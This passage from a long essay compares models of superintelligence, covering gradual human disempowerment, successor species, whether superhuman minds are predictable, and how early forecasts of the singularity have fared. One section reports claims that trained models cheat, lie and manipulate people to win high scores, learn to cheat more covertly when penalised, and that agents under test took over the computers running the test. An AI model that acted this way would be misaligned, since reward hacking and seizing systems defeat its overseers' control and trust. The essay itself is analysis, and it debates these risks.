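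The arrangement has a weakness on Earth, because the companies may manipulate the people whose votes are supposed to control them. They compete for human customers, so they study human psychology more and more closely, and Moravec expects them to steer people with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of his later book *Robot*, describes people as only nominal owners of the companies and reports his suggestion that we may end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

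In Moravec's model, the greater danger is in space. In a 1995 interview that Elon University excerpts, he imagined a company going bankrupt and leaving its research division in space with nobody in charge. The result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He suggested that the companies' police duties could extend to defending the planet, but the defenders would have to obey Earth's limits while the attackers grew without any. Moravec admitted in *Robot* that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever" (quoted in a 2001 email by Fehlinger).

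### Losing influence without a takeover

Moravec's pensioners live on taxes from industries that don't need them, and it isn't obvious that the payments would continue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI ever tried to seize it:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
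2. These systems also need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Even ideas need living people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out.
3. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. Firms and countries that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't.
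4. As the need for people fades, so does the pressure to treat them well. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies loses little by ignoring its citizens, and an automated police force won't refuse to break up their protests.
5. Attempts to fix one system put more strain on another. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, for example, people depend on the state at the moment when it has stopped depending on them.

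Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but their share of the decisions shrinks. Suppose people direct 99% of all spending today and AIs direct 1%, and that human spending grows by 2% a year and AI spending by 20%. After 40 years, people spend more than twice as much as they do now but direct only 13% of the total. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

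The best evidence comes from states funded by oil. Moravec used Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to show that people can be content without working hard. Kulveit and colleagues use oil states to show that a government which doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Both can be right, so Moravec's retired humans might be comfortable and still have very little political influence. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they only partly test the argument.

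#### The main objections

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, accepts that wages would disappear but points out that income from capital would go to its owners, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything above that. On this view, power would concentrate in a few people instead of passing to machines.

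The notes also raise the question of how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose control if they had truthful, superhuman advisers. There are few such leaders, so they could probably agree on limits. The notes include a guess that everyone being disempowered despite having AIs that reliably do what people want is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AIs that don't.

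This is a good objection to the claim that everyone loses influence, but people who own no shares could still lose theirs. Ownership may not protect shareholders for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The notes also give a stronger version of the argument, in which about twenty AI companies in several rival blocs compete to sell AIs that flatter their users. People gain an advantage over each other by letting their AIs pursue worthless projects, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They then choose AIs that play down the danger. Most people in this scenario have reasons to avoid the truth, even though everyone has access to it.

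*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that a slow problem leaves people time to study it as it develops, with help from AI, and respond. This is less reassuring because the usual ways of responding depend on people being needed. A strike works only if somebody wants the strikers' labour, and an army can refuse to fire on a crowd only if it is made up of people. If the disempowerment argument is right, people will be best able to respond early, before most of them feel much harm.

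The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), thinks such scenarios leave out how society would react. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so people drift towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects conflict and political movements, some of them in response to what people *expect* AI to do. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any technological one. He is probably right that the decline wouldn't be smooth. But opposition can fail, and a government frightened by it might automate its police faster.

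People can also rely on AI without losing power to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that deferring to an AI is harmful only when it distorts a person's picture of reality or leads to judgements that aren't really the person's own. The study predicts that people will compete first against teams of humans and AIs, and only later against AIs working alone. If so, the early stages might look like ordinary competition between workers.

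Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them would fall behind countries that don't. They also say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome.

#### Why this threatens the collective models

The global brain is made of people, but that may not protect them. Wright already counts AIs among its neurons, and McDougal wonders whether people will make themselves unnecessary in his version. If AIs do the thinking better, the network can keep growing while people stay connected but contribute less and less to it.

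Similarly, Brin's planetary mind has a reason to protect people because it does some of its thinking with their minds, but that reason weakens if the mind finds something better to think with. In Chislenko's market, agents can refuse to deal with anyone who has nothing they want. In all of these models, people can lose influence without being absorbed. A person could meet every condition for surviving as a separate mind in a group and still have no effect on what the group does.

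Teilhard's Omega is an exception because it values people for their own sake. But people must first build the noosphere, and Teilhard wanted those who lost their jobs to machines to take up research, which AI now does as well. His union could still include people who contribute nothing, as a loving family does, but only if its members chose to keep them.

### Does technology spread faster than it advances?

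In his 1998 comment, Anders Sandberg asked whether new technology would spread quickly enough to keep small differences between groups from becoming enormous. Exponential growth makes differences grow exponentially too, and the groups that are ahead can best afford the next advance. But people also spread technology by trading, publishing and copying each other. Sandberg's example was the mobile phone, which Swedes nicknamed the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost all owners were rich. By 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes had one, and it was no longer a sign of wealth.

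A simple formula makes the comparison more exact. If a technology doubles in power every *T* years, and a group gets it *L* years after the leaders, then:

leaders' advantage = 2^(L/T)

If the leaders' technology takes ten years to reach everyone else and doubles in power every ten years, the leaders' technology is twice as powerful as everyone else's. With the same delay, it is 32 times as powerful if the doubling time is two years, and about 1,000 times as powerful if the doubling time is one year. So inequality can grow even if technology spreads faster than it ever has, provided the doubling time shrinks by a larger factor than the delay.

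Sandberg doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything, because modern projects need specialists from many fields, and hiring them makes the group larger. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep advancing by itself was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy. This was a good argument when every specialist was a person. But a company with thousands of capable AI agents could have its own specialists in every field, so the smallest self-sufficient group may now be much smaller.

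Vinge expected geography to matter less, because new technology would be so cheap to install that people would scrap what they already had. He thought the result might be a "third world" scattered through every country, perhaps city block by city block, with severe social strains.

Sandberg argued that genetic therapy would produce a hereditary upper class only if it took much longer than a human generation to spread. That seems right about families, but therapy applied to embryos can't help people already born, so those born too early would miss out for good. Uploads and implants might allow upgrades at any age, which would make their price more important.

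Nearly everyone might have an excellent AI assistant while a few people own the companies that run these assistants. Mobile phones, Sandberg's example, spread very widely without giving their users much control over the telephone companies. Fast diffusion can therefore reduce inequality in what people can do without changing inequality of power.

### Could a greater successor make up for losing us?

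Some people think it wouldn't matter if humans lost everything to a greater kind of mind. Moravec called intelligent machines the "children of our minds", according to The Futurist. He expected them to learn our skills and share our goals and values. According to Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), he considered our replacement desirable as well as inevitable. Yudkowsky also put the singularity ahead of humanity in 1998, before he changed his mind.

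This view is more defensible than it may sound. Few of us wish that evolution had stopped with our ape ancestors, and good parents hope their children will surpass them. If the successors could understand more, live longer and care about each other more deeply, insisting that the future belong to our species might seem like prejudice.

But parents who want their children to surpass them don't usually expect the children to take their house and let them starve. The comparison supports making greater minds, and perhaps letting them inherit the world after we are gone, but not getting rid of the people who are already here. Someone who thinks a better population would justify this would have to accept the same reasoning if a group of unusually gifted humans proposed to replace everyone else.

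The successors might also not be conscious. Kulveit and colleagues recall Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children", which describes a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared. If nobody is there to enjoy the knowledge and the long lives, most of the reasons for welcoming the successors no longer apply.

Even conscious successors might not keep the values that made them seem worth having. Moravec expects Exes to stay decent because immortal beings with excellent memories would refuse to deal with cheats. That gives Exes a reason to treat useful partners well, but humans would have little to offer them. He also says that natural selection will ultimately determine which values survive, and he can't know that it will favour kindness.

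In the book excerpt that accompanies the interview with Blair, Moravec imagines a less violent replacement. An expanding "cyberspace" records all the matter it reaches before turning it into computers. The inhabitants of a planet carry on as simulations, without being asked and without noticing. As with Tipler's resurrected dead, who aren't asked either, whether they survive depends on whether a copy of a person is that person.

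Handing over decisions is a much milder proposal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AIs really want what is good for us, refusing to let them decide could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. A patient who lets a good surgeon decide gives up some control and benefits. But the patient can usually find another surgeon, while a civilisation that had handed over everything might not be able to reverse that.

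Brin was less willing to let humanity end. In 1998 he asked whether, if artificial beings are going to replace organic humans, we can design them to think of themselves as human, or whether we will become obsolete. Successors that considered themselves human might feel some loyalty to us and want to carry on what we had started. Human history would then continue, even if nobody had a human body.

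Thinking of itself as human wouldn't be enough to make a machine safe for us. People who think of themselves as human have enslaved and killed each other throughout history. A machine that thought of itself as something else might still treat us very kindly, as many people treat their dogs. Brin also hoped that our descendants would sometimes look back on us with respect. They could do so even if we had all died, so people who are alive when the successors arrive have good reason to ask for more, including somewhere to live and the power to refuse.

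## Can the models be tested, or is the future they describe unknowable?

People can bargain with their successors in advance only if they can foresee something about them. Vinge doubted that they could. He told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that things would be "completely unknowable" after the singularity. In a 2008 interview that appears in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he still held that a human could no more understand a superhuman than a goldfish could follow the interview, and said he probably believed in this limit more strongly than most people.

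If Vinge is right, comparing models is mostly a waste of time. Bostrom pointed out a worse consequence in 1998. If we can't know anything about the world after the singularity, we have no reason to prefer one way of bringing it about over another, because we can't tell what difference our choices would make.

### Is there a kind of thought that people can't reach?

Hanson replied that minds don't fall on a single scale where each is baffled by everything far above it. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have a general language that can describe almost anything, including minds unlike their own. Hanson noted that even some very stupid programs can handle most things that are explained to them in enough detail. Groups of people also manage systems too complex for any one member.

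*Incomprehensible Minds*, a July 1998 post to the Extropians list, discusses a complaint by older researchers that each generation reinvents the same concepts of mind under new names. This repetition might mean that the field has already found most of the important concepts or, if Vinge is right, that minds like ours can't grasp the others, but it doesn't by itself show which.

Damien Sullivan argued more boldly that a broad-minded person could understand anything a superhuman did, given time and data. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and a person can act as one. Sullivan therefore compared superhumans and humans to computers with different amounts of memory. A difference in kind would be more like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no sign of anything that far above us.

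But the time needed could be very long. Someone working through a trillion steps of a program at one step a second would need about 32,000 years, and might still have no idea why the program worked. So Sullivan's argument doesn't show that people could keep up, or that following a computation means understanding it. Hanson's argument is stronger because it claims less. People may be able to understand what sort of mind they are dealing with without following all its thoughts.

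Hal Finney, another member of the list, thought even the comparison with insects left some hope of prediction. Butterflies avoid large animals, and cockroaches thrive in people's houses. Their instincts contain, in effect, a simple model of the human behaviour that matters to them. Finney suggested that we might predict superhumans in the same limited way. But insects got their instincts from living near other animals for a very long time, and those instincts often fail when people do something new, such as spraying insecticide. We have no such history with superhumans, so we would have to work out our rules in advance.

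### Vinge's partial retreat

In 1998 Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson and said he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He still leaned towards the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend only a weaker one, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively" different and less knowable.

Hanson replied that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, and that their main disagreement was now about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be unimaginable in a billion years. Vinge expected superhuman machines within a few decades, and thought they might transform themselves and the world just as much within a few years after that.

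In 2008 Vinge added that the limit might not matter if people became more intelligent along the way. Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he intended to "ride that curve" and that what was going on would be quite clear to him. This may be true of people whose intelligence is enhanced in time, but it doesn't help anyone comparing the models now, without enhancement.

### Which predictions survive?

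Michael Nielsen argued that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think he very likely would. Nielsen suggested starting predictions about superhumans with what they can't do.

According to relativity, for example, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so both are very probably impossible. Computer science sets limits too. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of a huge network of logic gates from a short description of it. A description a few hundred bits long can specify more gates than there are atoms in the visible universe, and mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently.

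Without superhuman help, people can find limits on what superhumans could achieve. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Vinge had speculated that superhumans could achieve any goal that people could state and objectively measure, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals they could not achieve.

Predictions based on physical limits, such as the speed of light, are the most reliable, but they cover little of what most people want to know, such as whether humans will keep the right to vote.

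Predictions from incentives are more useful but less certain. Bostrom thought that if several independent agents competed, economics could be used to predict some of their behaviour. He also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That seems reasonable if its goals are ambitious, since more matter and energy would help with nearly all such goals, but a mind with modest goals might not expand. His broader argument, that the first superintelligence's values would determine the future, helps with prediction only if someone knows what those values are.

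A superintelligence's specific actions are much harder to predict. A beginner at chess can be confident that a grandmaster will win, but can't predict the grandmaster's moves. A beginner who could predict every move could play as well as the grandmaster. So if we know what a superintelligence wants, we can predict some of its results better than its methods.

We can predict even less about what its experience would be like. Bostrom's example is a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. Even if we knew this was the goal, we might be unable to work out what the universe would look like or imagine how such pleasure would feel. Teilhard's claim that people would feel more fully themselves in Omega is therefore almost impossible to check beforehand. Claims about who would control the energy supply or who could switch a machine off are easier to assess.

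### Porter's matrix

Each axis of Mitchell Porter's proposed grid is a question that divides the scenarios, and each empty cell is a scenario that nobody has developed. Ten yes-or-no questions would give 1,024 cells, but two questions are enough to show how the grid works.

The first question is whether the superintelligence acts as one agent or many. The second is whether people, including uploads, do some of its thinking.

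| | People do some of the thinking | People do none of it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Teilhard's noosphere, Brin's planetary mind, McDougal's planetary brain, Heylighen's global brain | Yudkowsky's seed AI, Bostrom's machine singleton, Tipler's universal mind |
| Many agents | Kurzweil's enhanced people, Hanson's ems, Evans and colleagues' partnership of people and AIs | Drexler's services, Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork, Moravec's robot companies |

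Every cell contains a model, but some of the placements are debatable. Heylighen's global brain is in the top row because he expects it to make decisions as a whole, but today's network belongs in the bottom row. People could trade in Chislenko's market without being essential to it, so it could go in either cell of the bottom row. A model can also move between cells, since a million copies of one AI might start out as many agents and become one as they learned to coordinate.

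The top left cell contains the most models, including both Teilhard's and Brin's, even though Brin was trying to depart from Teilhard. A third question, whether people remain separate persons, would distinguish Brin's model from the absorption he feared, but not from Teilhard's model, because Teilhard would give the same answer as Brin.

The three questions produce eight cells, and the one for many agents, each made up of people who have merged, is nearly empty. Vinge's 1996 essay comes closest, but the minds he describes keep joining and splitting. If hiveminds were instead permanent rivals, they could keep each other in check, as Brin wants AIs to do, but the people inside them would have lost their independence.

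The matrix doesn't show which cell is right. Porter made fun of this in the email discussion, saying he had settled the main questions about the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He concluded, among other things, that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible and that Bostrom was right about the singleton.

### How have Vinge's signs fared?

In 1998 Vinge named three signs that a singularity was on its way. He didn't choose them to distinguish between models of superintelligence, so a sign can appear without being evidence for one model over another.

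#### Software that people grow

The first sign was a shift from deterministic software to less predictable, more biological methods. Vinge expected large systems to stay too hard to build without them. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years, animals might be the best comparison for the most powerful systems. He argued that people would accept such systems even where lives were at stake, because they had trusted animals before, and he gave Lassie as an example.

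This sign has clearly appeared, though somewhat later than he guessed. Companies now train large neural networks instead of programming their behaviour directly, and the results often surprise them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures on the subject in November 2026. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, as a dog may learn to steal food only when its owner is out. In one incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test.

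This is strong evidence against the future in which software stays too hard to build. It also weakens Bostrom's method of prediction, which assumes that a machine gets its creators' values. But it doesn't distinguish between a single machine, a society of machines and a global brain with AIs in it, since companies could grow the software for any of them.

#### Lasting unemployment

Vinge's second sign was lasting technological unemployment. In 1993 he had expected truly productive work to become the preserve of an ever smaller elite.

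In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviews 18 months of AI forecasts. He finds that AI has had no large effect on employment or GDP so far, as most forecasters expected. AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, so a large effect by then would have been surprising.

Radiology shows how AI can become good at a task without eliminating the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiologists would disappear within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes his explanation of why they didn't. AI made scans cheaper to read, so hospitals did more of them. Hinton had also based his idea of the profession on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. The piece cites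 a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by roughly 26% over the coming decades.

Neither reason guarantees that the jobs will last. More scans mean more work for people only while radiologists do something the AI can't. If AI learns the rest of the job, it could do the extra work too.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which came true, from the prediction that it would transform the world. The lack of disruption, which he finds puzzling, fits Max More's Surge well, because More expected organisations to take years to adapt. But it also fits the model of a single machine improving itself inside a laboratory, which need not put anyone out of work until late in the process.

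#### No shortage of researchers

The third sign was that the most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. This has partly happened. OpenAI could put ten thousand agents on one mathematical problem, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But people still choose most research directions, and the leading companies are short of chips. AI has relieved the shortage mainly in work whose answers a computer can check.

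This sign favours models in which machines become superhuman before people do. It doesn't show whether those machines will act as one agent. Human researchers who direct many AIs would also fit the lower left cell.

### How have the dates fared?

Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within the next thirty. In 1993, Vinge therefore gave specific dates for his prediction, so that the deadline couldn't keep moving. Others also gave dates.

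| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | By 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Vinge (1995): the singularity, if his ideas are right | By 2045 | Open |
| Yudkowsky (1998): his target for the singularity | 2005 | Missed |
| Damien Broderick (1998): the singularity, which he called the Spike | Around 2050, perhaps as early as 2020 | Open |

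Yudkowsky had "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts, but he called it a target, not a prediction. His guess was the same as Vinge's, so only the target has failed. Broderick correctly said the singularity would not arrive within ten years.

Vinge's 1993 forecast looks much better now than it did in 2010, but it hasn't come true. AI is arguably superhuman at mathematics, but that is far from all intellectual work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that a system like GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar jobs, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

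Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had also underestimated progress, giving such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

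Forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% for 2025, and the best result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than forecasters expected. So people can sometimes predict AI's progress on an existing test over a year. But this doesn't show that they can predict when AI will surpass people at everything, and optimists can be decades early, as Good was.

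Opinion still varied widely in late 2026. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because AI had advanced so quickly in fields with checkable answers, and he thinks it will do the same in AI research.

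Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, outside Vinge's 1993 window but inside Broderick's. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

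### Why a correct date wouldn't identify the right model

If a superintelligence arrived in 2029, Vinge's forecast would be correct, but the date alone wouldn't show which of the four routes he listed had led to it. He could also have been right for the wrong reason, because he based his dates largely on the growth of computing power, and the decisive advance might turn out to be a better training method.

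The date when superintelligence arrives is evidence for one model over another only if that date is more likely under one than the other. Suppose you start out thinking that the first superintelligence is equally likely to be a single machine, a society of AIs, or people born from selected embryos. Arrival by 2030 has a 50% chance under each of the first two models and a 1% chance under the third. If superintelligence does arrive by 2030, and that is all you learn, you should put the first two at about 49.5% each and the third at about 1%. The date nearly rules out selected embryos but doesn't help you choose between a single machine and a society of AIs.

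Other observations would separate the models better. If one company's lead over its rivals kept growing, that would support the top row of the matrix. If people continued to improve the results of the best AI systems, that would support the left column. In chess, people improved the machines' results for some years and then stopped being useful, so a test of mixed teams has to continue as the machines improve. Researchers can run such tests before a superintelligence exists and without understanding its thoughts.
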